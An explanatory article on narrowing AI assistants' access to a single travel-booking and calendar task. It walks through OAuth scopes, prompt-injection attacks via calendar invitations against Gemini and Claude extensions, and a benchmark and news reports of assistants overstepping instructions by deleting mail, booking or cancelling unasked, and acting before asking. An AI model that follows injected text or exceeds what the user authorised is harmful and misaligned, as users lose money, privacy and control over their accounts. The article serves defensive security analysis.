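# Limiting an AI Assistant to One Task When It Books Travel or Manages a Calendar

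## What an assistant receives when you connect a calendar or a travel account

AI assistants that act for consumers are programs, built on language models, that work inside other companies' services: they search for flights, pay for tickets, add events to calendars and send invitations. An assistant can do none of this without access to an account, and the companies that run the accounts give out access in large pieces. A user who wants one flight may have to open a whole calendar, a whole airline account and a whole credit card. Limiting an assistant to one task means cutting that access down to what a single request needs. Suppose the request is this:

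> Book a nonstop flight from Boston to Lisbon, 12 to 16 March, for no more than $700 in all, and put it on my calendar with Ana as the only invitee.

The request contains a route, a type of flight, two dates, a price ceiling and a guest list of one. These are task limits, which are restrictions that come from this request and apply only to it. Next month the same user may be willing to pay $2,000 to fly to Tokyo and invite the whole office to lunch. The request also calls for several operations. An operation is one concrete action with its details filled in, such as paying $640 to a named airline, while paying, with no amount or payee specified, is only a kind of action. Much of the difficulty with access comes from the difference between an operation and a kind of action.

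Consumer assistants that handle such errands now include OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers, and Meta's Muse. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that many users bought a Mac Mini to run OpenClaw, presumably because they trust their own machine more. However, an assistant's credentials permit the same actions wherever it runs.

An assistant might need three credentials for the Lisbon request: an OAuth grant for the calendar, a browser login for the airline's website, and a card or other payment credential for the fare.

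### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is the standard that lets a user allow one program to act in an account at another service without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could get into everything in her account. With OAuth, she signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token, a digital credential that gives access to the photos she agreed to share.

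In the Lisbon case, the assistant corresponds to the printing service and the calendar to the photo site. Google describes the sequence for its own services roughly as follows.

1. Before any user arrives, the assistant's developer registers the program with Google and receives an identifier, and in most cases a secret, by which Google recognises it.
2. The user presses a button to connect the calendar. The assistant sends the user's browser to a Google address that carries the names of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, and it usually covers a kind of action, such as editing events.
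3. Google signs the user in and shows a consent screen with the permissions on it. The user types the password on Google's own page, so the assistant never sees it.
4. If the user accepts at least one permission, Google returns an access token (or a code that the assistant exchanges for one), together with a list of the scopes that the token covers.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each call it makes to the calendar. Here the call would create an event, with a start, an end, a title and a guest. Google checks the token and carries out the call.
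6. Access tokens expire. If the assistant also holds a refresh token, it uses that to collect a new access token.

The user decides at the third step, on a consent screen that doesn't mention Lisbon. The screen is the same whether the user wants to add one event or have an assistant manage the calendar all year. Google advises developers to request a permission only when the app needs it. For example, an app that saves events should wait until the user presses "Add to Calendar". The request then comes closer to the task, but the permission is as broad as it would have been at sign-up.

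The fifth step does not make up for this either. A calendar token does not give access to the user's contacts, but within the calendar, Google notes, a program can send the same token "multiple times for similar operations". Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a server that receives one cannot distinguish the call the user wanted from any other call that the scope permits. It would accept the same token for the event with Ana and for an event with forty strangers.

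The sixth step produces standing access, which remains usable after the task ends. According to an earlier Google list, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, a token stops working if the user revokes it, it goes unused for six months, the user changes the password (where the token covers Gmail), or the account has too many tokens. Google's current page puts that last limit at 100 refresh tokens per account for each program, after which a new one cancels the oldest. None of these events depends on the trip ending on 16 March, and an assistant that checks the calendar every morning would never leave its token unused for six months. Microsoft's system makes lasting access a separate request, called `offline_access`. Cronofy, a scheduling firm, explains that without it a program gets only short-lived tokens and fails once they run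 out, which gives developers a reason to request it every time.

### The calendar scopes and what they leave open

Google's *CalendarScopes*, a reference page for programmers, lists seventeen scopes for the calendar. Google's guide to the same service lists three more, for add-ons that run inside Calendar. The table shows all twenty and places each read-only scope beside the one that also allows changes, if the two are otherwise the same.

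| Google scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `calendar` | See, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can open |
| `calendar.readonly` | See and download those calendars |
| `calendar.events` (`.readonly`) | View and edit (or only view) events on all the user's calendars |
| `calendar.events.owned` (`.readonly`) | See, create, change and delete (or only see) events on calendars the user owns |
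| `calendar.events.public.readonly` | See events on public calendars |
| `calendar.freebusy` | See the user's availability |
| `calendar.events.freebusy` | See availability on calendars the user has access to |
| `calendar.app.created` | Make secondary calendars, and see, create, change and delete events on them |
| `calendar.calendars` (`.readonly`) | See and change (or only see) calendar properties such as title and time zone; the wider version can also create secondary calendars |
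| `calendar.calendarlist` (`.readonly`) | See, add and remove (or only see) subscriptions to calendars |
| `calendar.acls` (`.readonly`) | See and change (or only see) who shares the calendars the user owns |
| `calendar.settings.readonly` | View the user's calendar settings |
| `calendar.addons.execute` | Run as a Calendar add-on |
| `calendar.addons.current.event.read` and `.write` | See, or edit, events that the user opens in Calendar |

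Some of these are quite narrow. An assistant that only has to find a free week could work with availability alone. One that keeps trips on a calendar it created could leave the user's main calendar untouched. The add-on scopes come closest to limiting access to a single event, since they apply to whichever event the user has open, but they can't be used to add the Lisbon trip because its event does not exist yet. Google's *Events*, the reference page for the call that creates an event, lists four scopes that permit the call: `calendar`, `calendar.events`, `calendar.events.owned` and `calendar.app.created`.

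Microsoft offers fewer permissions. A program that acts for a signed-in user can request `Calendars.ReadBasic` (events without their body text, attachments and extensions), `Calendars.Read` (events in full) or `Calendars.ReadWrite` (create, read, update and delete events). Two more, `Calendars.Read.Shared` and `Calendars.ReadWrite.Shared`, extend reading and writing to calendars that other people have shared with the user. No permission covers availability alone, so Cronofy uses `Calendars.ReadBasic` for it. There is also no permission limited to calendars that the program created, and none between reading and full control. To add one event, an assistant must request `Calendars.ReadWrite`, which Microsoft labels "Have full access to user calendars".

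Set against the Lisbon request, even Google's longer list covers very little.

| Part of the request | Closest Google calendar scope | What the scope leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Put it on my calendar | `calendar.events.owned`, or `calendar.app.created` for a separate calendar | Any number of new events, and changes to the events already there |
| 12 to 16 March | None | Any date, and events that repeat |
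| Ana as the only invitee | None | Any valid email address, and any number of them |
| Nonstop, Boston to Lisbon | None | The whole choice of flight |
| No more than $700 in all | None | The whole price |

The guest list is the only task limit here that falls entirely within the calendar. In Google's call, guests are an ordinary field that the assistant fills in as it does the title, and none of the four scopes restricts it. Google lets guests invite other people by default, so if the user wants Ana to be the only invitee, the assistant must enter only her and also switch that setting off. According to Google's *Create events*, a new event appears on the primary Google calendars of everyone on the guest list, so the effects extend beyond the user's account.

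The last two rows concern booking a flight, which a calendar can't do, but an airline that offered OAuth with a scope for making bookings would not learn about Lisbon or the $700 either. Sharma and colleagues describe a parallel case in which a user wants an assistant to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the assistant may make transfers, so it never learns the amount, the recipient, or that the user wants only one transfer. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes could not close this gap.

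Programs often have more access than they need, partly because providers don't always offer permissions that match the task. Jicoo's *Microsoft 365 Permissions Required for Calendar Integration* explains that the scheduling app creates, updates and deletes only events made through Jicoo, but requests `Calendars.ReadWrite` because Microsoft has no narrower write permission. In *More granualar calendar permissions (free/busy)*, sebastianheil (2021) asked Microsoft for a more granular way to share availability, and another customer replied that outside firms needed to write to calendars under tighter restrictions, without access to attachments and meeting notes.

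The other reason is the developer's choice. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* lists the full `calendar` scope, which also allows deleting whole calendars, as the requirement for creating an event, although Google would accept `calendar.events`. A user who sees Okta's consent screen cannot tell whether the task needs that much access or the developer just chose to request it.

Cronofy tells worried users that its consent screen mentions permanent deletion of calendars because some of its functions need the full scope, but that it has written no code that deletes a calendar. That is a fair reassurance for ordinary software, which can't use a permission without code to do so, but a weaker one for an AI assistant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older software agents, whose designers fixed the possible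 actions in advance, with language-model agents, which turn a goal into a plan and choose their calls as they go. An assistant with the full scope can delete a calendar even if nobody wrote a feature for doing so, unless the developer has withheld the deleting tool.

### A login in a browser, and a card

If an airline offers no OAuth grant for bookings, the assistant can still use the airline's website as a person would, reading pages and clicking in a browser where the user has signed in. Much of this method's appeal is that it needs no cooperation from the airline. It also gives the assistant much broader access than any calendar scope does.

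After a login, a website usually recognises the user by a cookie that the browser sends with every request. An assistant that controls the browser sends the same cookie. There is no consent screen, no scope limiting the session, and no separate token identifying the assistant, so the airline receives the assistant's clicks as the user's. The airline might guess from the speed or pattern of the clicks that software is making them, but it still wouldn't know what the user asked for. An assistant asked to buy one ticket to Lisbon can therefore do anything the account allows, such as cancel the user's trip in April, spend the miles, or change the name on another booking.

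Some users will give the assistant the password itself, a practice OAuth was meant to replace. Hardt lists the objections. The outside program has to store the password, and it gains "overly broad access" that the user cannot limit to a set time or to part of the account. The user cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all the others. Anyone who breaks into the program gets the password and everything it protects. If the user signs in personally and lends the assistant the open session, the assistant doesn't store the password and an intruder can't steal it from there, but the assistant's access is just as broad while the session lasts.

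Payment credentials restrict the assistant even less. A card number, expiry date and security code can pay for a flight to Lisbon, a flight to Lima or a television, and the seller can't tell from them what the cardholder meant to buy. The credit limit caps the damage, but the bank set it based on the user's finances, and it may be many times higher than $700. Often the assistant doesn't need the card details, because if the user has saved a card in the airline account, logging in is enough to pay with it.

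### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For the Lisbon request, the assistant needs only to pay once, up to $700, for one itinerary and to create one event with one guest. It doesn't need to read what the user is doing in June. The paper's glossary defines a permission as a form of access, such as reading or writing. Today's calendar scopes mostly follow that pattern, so users grant access by type of action rather than by task.

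Besides having too much access, a program may use its access on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory, though the compiler was not supposed to write to it. Customers had no permission to write there, but they could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, reconstruct how a customer could give the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, which it was,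 so the notes overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and the operating system did not check whose authority it was using for this write.

An assistant with a calendar token is a deputy of the same sort. It holds the user's authority, and it reads text from airlines, search results, emails and other people's invitations. Prompt injection is text placed in such material that the assistant then follows as an instruction. For example, a hotel page might contain a line, perhaps invisible to a human reader, telling any AI that reads it to forward the traveller's itinerary to some address. A language model receives both the user's request and the hotel's page as text, and it may let the page override the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker with no rights in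 the account uses the user's rights. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because every call that follows carries a valid token and stays inside the granted scope.

An assistant writes to the calendar on the user's authority, but it also reads the calendar, where other people can add text by sending an invitation.

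## How assistants go beyond the task they were given

Suppose the user makes the Lisbon request and later finds the trip on the calendar with forty strangers invited. The assistant may have followed a prompt injection in an invitation someone sent the user, or it may have copied the guest list from an earlier event without any attack. Both would be overreach, which is any action outside what the user authorized, and the calendar would receive the same call with the same token in either case.

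The evidence needed depends on the cause, though. If security researchers carry out an attack once, they have shown that an attacker could do the same. Measuring how often assistants overreach without an attacker requires testing them on many tasks.

### Attacks through a calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini, Google's assistant, through its web application, its mobile application and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. The attacker needs the victim's email address, but no special hardware and no access to the victim's account or the model. The attacker puts text in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document and sends it to the victim. The text stays in the inbox or calendar until the user asks Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up. Gemini then retrieves the calendar events, including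 the attacker's text, and may use its permissions for the attacker.

Gemini had many permissions. One language model received the user's request, planned the steps and handed each step to an agent with its own tools for a particular service, such as Gmail, Calendar, Drive or Google Home. The program that answered a question about Tuesday's meetings could therefore also switch on a boiler.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks in five classes, which differ in how far the injected text reaches. In short-term context poisoning, the text changes what Gemini tells the user during one conversation, so the user might see abuse, disinformation or a phishing message. In permanent memory poisoning, the text enters the information Gemini keeps about the user and affects later conversations. Tool misuse turns a service's own tools against the user, for example by deleting calendar events. Automatic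 agent invocation activates another Google service, such as Google Home, which the researchers used to open windows and turn on a boiler in an apartment. Automatic app invocation starts other programs on the phone, so the researchers could stream video of the user through Zoom and find the user's location through the web browser. They also extracted emails and meeting details.

The table compares these outcomes with the access that Gemini would need to answer the question "What meetings do I have this week?"

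| Outcome | Access it used | Does the question need it? |
|---|---|---|
| False or abusive answers | Reading events and replying to the user | Yes |
| Deleted events | Changing the calendar | No |
| Leaked meeting details | Reading events, and a way to send the details out | Only the reading |
| Leaked emails | Reading mail, and a way to send it out | No |
| User's location revealed | Opening the phone's browser | No |
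| Video of the user | Starting Zoom | No |
| Boiler, lights and windows operated | Controlling Google Home | No |

If Gemini could only read this week's events and reply, the injected text would still reach it, because the text arrives with the events Gemini has to read. The attacker could still make Gemini give false answers or show the user a phishing message, which the user might believe, but could do little else.

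The Lisbon request needs more access than a question about meetings, because the assistant has to pay for something and invite someone. An injection on an airline's page could make the assistant choose a worse fare or add the attacker to the guest list. Limiting the invitees to Ana would keep the attacker off the list, but a $700 ceiling would still allow a bad fare of $690. The request as worded doesn't require the assistant to read existing events, so an assistant that could only add the new event would never read a stranger's invitation.

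Nassi and colleagues rated the danger by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the car industry. They score each threat for impact and likelihood and combine the two in a matrix. Impact is the worst of the threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

For example, suppose an attack needs a laptop (3), someone with a computing degree or similar skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). The average score is 2.5, and any attack that scores 2.4 or more counts as very likely. If the attack leaks the user's calendar events, the privacy impact is severe and the matrix gives a very high risk. If it leaks emails, both the impact and the risk are critical. If it only deletes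 a meeting that the user can easily restore, the impact is minor and the risk is medium.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. However, their likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be, and they tested only their own accounts. They also mention that few such attacks had occurred outside research. The ratings are good evidence that a stranger could have done serious damage with little effort, but they don't measure how many users have been harmed.

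The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against a product in use. Google also said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected text. According to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*, Google tested all the scenarios and further variants internally, and the defences are now active in every Gemini application. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

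### Attacks since Google's repairs

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed another attack that began with an invitation. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that when the user asked an innocent question about their schedule, Gemini gave a harmless reply but also created a new event with a full summary of the user's private meetings in its description. In many company calendars, the attacker could open that event and read the summary.

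Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) gives "Am I free on Saturday?" as an example of a question that would set off the attack. To answer it, an assistant needs only the user's availability, which Google offers as a separate permission scope. An assistant with that scope alone couldn't read the text of an invitation or create an event to hold the summary. The attack required only reading and writing in one calendar, without a second service such as Zoom or Google Home, because other people could see what Gemini wrote there.

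Android Authority reported that Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier research. Google has since added protections against this attack too.

In February the browser security firm LayerX reported a more serious outcome on Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The flaw involved Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Claude to tools on the user's computer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, these extensions run with full privileges on the machine, so they can read files, run commands and reach stored passwords. LayerX asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it", and Claude treated this as permission to carry out instructions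 in an event. Whoever sent the event could then run code on the computer. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users, and its researcher Roy Paz gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it was outside the company's threat model because users choose to install these tools and grant them permission to run without prompts. Users do grant that access, but someone who permits a tool to run code hasn't asked it to run any particular code, least of all code that a stranger put in a calendar event. The request to "take care of it" was vague, but it could reasonably cover replying to an invitation or moving a meeting, neither of which requires running programs. Paz complained that users have to give these tools deep access to benefit from them, and that no provider then accepts responsibility for the result.

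A later attack on Gemini used phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Signal instead of the calendar. Yair, one of the researchers behind the 2025 study, published the work in June at the security firm SafeBreach. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* lists outcomes much like the earlier ones, including altered answers, misuse of connected tools and poisoned long-term memory. Google responded by improving its classifiers, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users.

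Google has repaired each flaw that these researchers reported, but they have kept finding other ways to get Gemini to read their text. An assistant that reads messages from strangers will probably keep receiving injected text that its filters miss. The harm to the user depends largely on what else the assistant can do at the time.

### Measuring overreach: AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user called Emily, who asks her assistant to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The assistant returns its suggestions, but it has already archived some of the threads and deleted a few messages without asking. Emily checks and finds she has lost only promotional emails. Most safety tests check for harm, so this assistant would pass them, even though it made a decision that Emily had kept for herself.

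Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to count such cases. Each task has an authorization contract, written A = (I, C, O). I is the user's instruction in ordinary language, C lists outcomes that would each complete the task, and O lists unauthorized actions that each count as overreach. For the Lisbon request, C might contain "booked a nonstop flight that fits the dates and the price", and O might contain "invited someone other than Ana". The assistant sees only I. A judge checks C and O separately, so an assistant can buy the right ticket and still overreach. The overreach rate is the share of runs that contain at least one action from O.

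The contracts are based on 44 real cases in which an assistant exceeded its instructions. Zhang and colleagues collected these cases from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task and made 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, for a total of 286 tasks in ten domains.

The tasks run in a sandbox of mock services, and the sandbox deliberately does not block the actions in O. The results therefore describe what assistants do when nothing outside them enforces a limit. A simulated user replies only when the assistant asks something, approving what the instruction covers and refusing what it doesn't.

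Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. They ran every combination in three harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and standing instructions and return the results of its actions. The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and it agreed with a human annotator on whether the assistant had overreached in 97 of the 100 runs that both examined.

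The assistants overreached in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Completion rate and overreach rate were uncorrelated across the 24 configurations, and overreach occurred in 19.1% of completed runs. GLM 5.3, which overreached most often, finished about 95% of its tasks. In another 106 runs, the assistant both overreached and failed the task. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales-style target figure in the user's workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

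| Comparison | Overreach rates | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low against high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | No |
| Overreach that does direct harm against overreach that does none (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% | No |
| Malicious injection against benign pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% and 23.5% | Yes |
| User consulted before completion against user not consulted | 14.0% and 21.6% | Yes |

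The overall rates were nearly equal at low and high reasoning effort, but two models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A user therefore can't rely on higher reasoning effort to keep an assistant closer to the request.

### Pressure from ordinary circumstances

The comparison between malicious and benign pressure is most relevant to the two causes of overreach. Zhang and colleagues describe 14 kinds of pressure, meaning conditions in a task that push an assistant beyond what the user authorized. Only two are malicious. The following examples, which are not from the benchmark, show how some of the benign ones might come up in the Lisbon task.

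| Benign pressure | Possible form in the Lisbon task |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | The user adds "and sort out whatever else I need" |
| An old instruction that no longer applies | The user once asked the assistant to invite the whole team to every trip, and has since changed jobs |
| Goals that conflict | Every nonstop flight costs more than $700 |
| Something nearby that looks urgent | A hotel booking for a different trip is about to expire |
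| An awkward permitted route | Staying within the request takes six steps, and a shortcut through another saved account takes one |
| Persuasion by someone without authority | The airline's chat agent says that travellers on this route usually add insurance |

In the matched pairs, which kept the same setting and stakes, assistants overreached more often under pressures like these than under a malicious injection. The difference was in the same direction for all four models and all three harnesses, though it was not significant for GLM 5.3 or OpenAI's harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user authorized. If so, an assistant might reject a suspicious command but still follow an old instruction about whom to invite.

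Injection could still be at least as dangerous as overreach. The benchmark tested a limited set of injections, whereas an attacker can choose the most damaging operation, rewrite a message that fails and send it to thousands of people. A success rate of 17.6% would also be very good for an attacker who only has to send an invitation. But the result does show that even a perfect defence against injection would leave a lot of overreach.

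The overall rate of 19.2% includes both unprompted overreach and overreach caused by malicious injections, which appear in 118 of the 286 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the assistant to go beyond what they authorized in one of them, but the data don't support this for everyday errands. The researchers started from cases in which an assistant had already overreached and put some pressure to overreach into every task, while many real requests to book a flight would contain none.

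Other features of the test could make the rate too low. The judge counted only the actions listed in O. If O listed only adding extra guests, and the assistant instead spent the user's air miles, the run would count as clean. Each run also ended after about five minutes or 35 turns, so the benchmark can't detect overreach that builds up over weeks of standing access. It didn't test OpenClaw, browser-based assistants or assistants that run permanently, all of which a consumer might well use to book travel. Twenty-six tasks concern travel, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate overreach rate for them.

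The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, giving 720 task-configuration pairs. The assistant overreached at least once in 24.3% of these pairs. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of pairs would include at least one instance (1 − 0.808³). The lower observed rate suggests that particular assistants overreach repeatedly on particular tasks and rarely on others. A user whose assistant handled the last three trips properly has learned something about similar trips, but not much about one that involves a new kind of pressure.

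Assistants consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. The overreach rate was lower in runs where the assistant consulted the user, even after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. This suggests that asking for approval may reduce overreach, but the correlation could also arise because some tasks both invite questions and offer fewer chances to overreach. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always replied and was instructed to refuse every action listed in O, while a real user might be asleep or might agree without reading.

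Assistants often asked their questions too late. In 68.4% of the runs where an assistant both overreached and asked the user something, its first question came after its first unauthorized action. In the Lisbon task, that would mean sending the invitations and then asking whether the guest list was correct.

It can be hard to say what counts as overreach. In one of the three cases where the human annotator and the model judge disagreed, a user asked the assistant to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also included the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this exceeded the request, but the judge treated the extra details as ordinary context.

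### Reports from people's own accounts

Instinct is an assistant that the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology offers by invitation. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that Instinct connects to a user's email, messages, screen, audio and location. It can operate a phone or computer as a person would, so it also works with services that provide no interface for programs. Its founder, Noah Shinn, says that travel accounts for more than half of its transactions.

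*KI-Agent mit Kreditkarte verprasst Hunderte Euro*, a summary in the Austrian newspaper Heute of reporting that began in The Atlantic, describes two costly errors by the AI agent Instinct. One user lost $300 because Instinct cancelled a flight prematurely. Another had to pay $200 because it booked a restaurant in Tokyo when he had asked only for options.

Heute also reports that Instinct can enter emailed login codes without human help. Websites send these codes to check that the account's owner is present. An assistant that can read the user's email can pass this check alone, and so can get into accounts the user never meant to connect.

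According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, Instinct sent an email on one user's behalf without consent. Libero Quotidiano describes another user who disconnected the assistant from a Google account and received a summary of his emails a few hours later. The assistant confirmed that it had stored the messages for later searches, and the company's terms allowed it to keep using data it had already indexed. Revoking an assistant's access token stops new calls to the account but doesn't delete copies that the assistant's maker already holds.

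TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* gives a similar warning, relaying the researcher Yue's account of what the assistant did to her inbox. TechCrunch could not verify what had happened. Those details matter for preventing a repeat, even though TechCrunch argued that they hardly affected the story's point that such assistants are still risky. An assistant that loses track of an instruction needs a different fix from one that never received a clear instruction.

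Some people are happy to leave assistants unattended for hours. One user told Fortune (2026) that he woke up to find his assistant had organized files, drafted project plans and booked travel overnight. Other early users described that kind of autonomy as unpredictable and laborious to manage. If an assistant makes a booking overnight that its user didn't ask for, the user may not find out until any free cancellation period has passed.

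An assistant can also take an unauthorized action by getting a detail of the task wrong. When OpenAI's browser assistant Operator was in preview, it booked a restaurant for an NZ Herald reporter but got a date wrong on a calendar. An event on the wrong day is outside what the user asked for, whatever the reason, and no calendar scope would have prevented it.

Unlike sandbox tests, individual cases like these can show that a failure happens in live accounts and costs real money, but they can't show how often it happens. Spear Street Technology has not disclosed how many people use Instinct, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate from two expensive errors. People are also more likely to publicize a lost flight than a harmless extra email, which many may never notice. The reports also don't establish the cause. Without a record of what the assistant read and what the user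 typed, an outsider can't rule out an injection or a badly worded request. The 44 cases behind AuthorizationBench came from public sources too, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may reflect which failures people document and share.

The two Instinct losses suggest what kind of limit might have helped. In Tokyo the user wanted options, so the assistant only needed to be able to search. If it had been unable to reserve a table, it could not have cost him $200. The cancelled flight is less simple, because if the user did intend to cancel it eventually, the assistant needed permission to cancel that booking but also a limit on when it could do so.

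## What a limit on destination, price or invitees would have to specify

A program that limits an assistant to one task has to check each operation the assistant proposes against the user's request before accepting or refusing it. Because the program can't compare a flight with a sentence, someone first has to turn the request into conditions on things the program can look up, such as an airport code, an amount in dollars or an email address. The Lisbon request is fairly precise, but it leaves out several conditions the program would need.

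### The ticket

The user wanted a nonstop flight from Boston to Lisbon, 12 to 16 March. If that means a round trip for one person next March, the conditions look like this, where BOS and LIS are the codes of the two cities' main airports.

| Part of the request | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Boston to Lisbon | Outbound: from = BOS, to = LIS. Return: from = LIS, to = BOS | One flight each way between these two airports |
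| Nonstop | stops = 0 in each direction | The plane lands nowhere on the way |
| 12 to 16 March | Outbound departs 2027-03-12. Return departs 2027-03-16 | Both dates are local to the airport of departure |
| Not stated | travellers = {user} | One ticket, in the name on the user's passport |

Lisbon is easy to specify as a destination because it has one main airport. London would need a set of airports, such as to ∈ {LHR, LGW}, and someone would have to decide whether to include Stansted, which is well outside the city. A limit to nonstop flights would also have to distinguish "nonstop" from "direct", which airlines use for a flight that keeps one flight number even if it lands on the way. A program that accepted "direct" could allow a flight that stops in the Azores.

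The dates could refer to departure or arrival. Most flights from Boston to Europe leave in the evening and arrive the next morning, so one that leaves on 12 March usually lands on the 13th. A user who wants to be in Lisbon on the 12th would usually have to leave on the 11th. The table treats both dates as departure dates, which is a reasonable guess.

The traveller's name matters for security as well as accuracy. Without a condition on the name, an attacker who controlled the assistant could have it buy a ticket in the attacker's name that met every limit the user stated: nonstop from Boston to Lisbon, on the right dates, for less than $700.

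The user didn't mention refunds either. A $640 nonrefundable ticket and a $690 fully refundable ticket both meet the conditions above. The program could permit anything the user left out, and then the assistant may buy the nonrefundable ticket. If it refused any ticket with a detail the user hadn't approved, it would refuse every ticket, because each one has a cabin, a fare class and rules about changes. Someone has to decide which fields need a condition.

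### The price

The user wrote "no more than $700 in all". Let p be everything the user has to pay for the flights, in US dollars:

p = fare + taxes + bags + seats + card fees

The condition is then p ≤ 700. A program that compared only the fare with the limit would accept a $640 ticket. But if the user needs to check a suitcase for $70, p is $710 and the ticket exceeds the limit. The program therefore needs the number of bags the user will bring and must include their fees when it evaluates the ticket, even if the user could pay those fees at the airport in March, months after the assistant buys the ticket.

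Currency conversion adds a cost that the seller can't see. Suppose a Portuguese seller charges €620, a euro costs $1.10, and the user's bank adds 3% to foreign purchases. The ticket costs $682, and the bank's fee of $20.46 brings the total to $702.46, which is over the $700 ceiling. The bank may not settle on an exchange rate until a day or two after the purchase. A program could add 5% to any price in euros before comparing it with the ceiling, but it would also reject some tickets whose final cost would have been just under $700.

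Even if p includes every cost, a ceiling on each purchase allows the assistant to buy two tickets at $640. Each one passes and together they cost $1,280. The program needs a running total to stop the second purchase. Let S be the amount the assistant has already paid for this task and n the number of tickets it has bought. A new ticket passes only if

S + p ≤ 700 and n = 0

The limit on the running total makes the ceiling on each purchase redundant, since any ticket over $700 would also exceed that limit. The count is still necessary because two $340 tickets cost $680, which is within the limit, and only the condition n = 0 prevents the second purchase.

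The limit should count tickets, not payments. If the assistant buys a $600 ticket today and pays a $70 bag fee tomorrow, it has made two payments for one trip and stayed under $700. A limit of one payment would stop it from adding the bag. The program should also lower S when the airline confirms a refund, but not before, because otherwise the assistant could spend money that never comes back. If the assistant cancels a $640 ticket and the airline returns $440, S falls to $200 and the assistant has $500 left for a replacement.

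#### Repeated requests

A program can enforce all of these conditions and still let the assistant buy the trip twice. Suppose the assistant sends a payment request and the airline charges the card, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The assistant gets only a timeout error, so it tries again. If the program counts only confirmed purchases, S and n are both still zero, so the program allows the second request.

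The program can prevent this by setting the money aside before the assistant pays. It treats the $640 as spent while the outcome is unknown, and releases it if the airline confirms that no sale took place. Counting every attempt as a purchase would also prevent the problem, but a failed request would then use up the only permitted purchase. Setting the money aside also helps if the assistant tries two airlines at the same moment. Otherwise, the program would check both requests against S = 0 and allow both.

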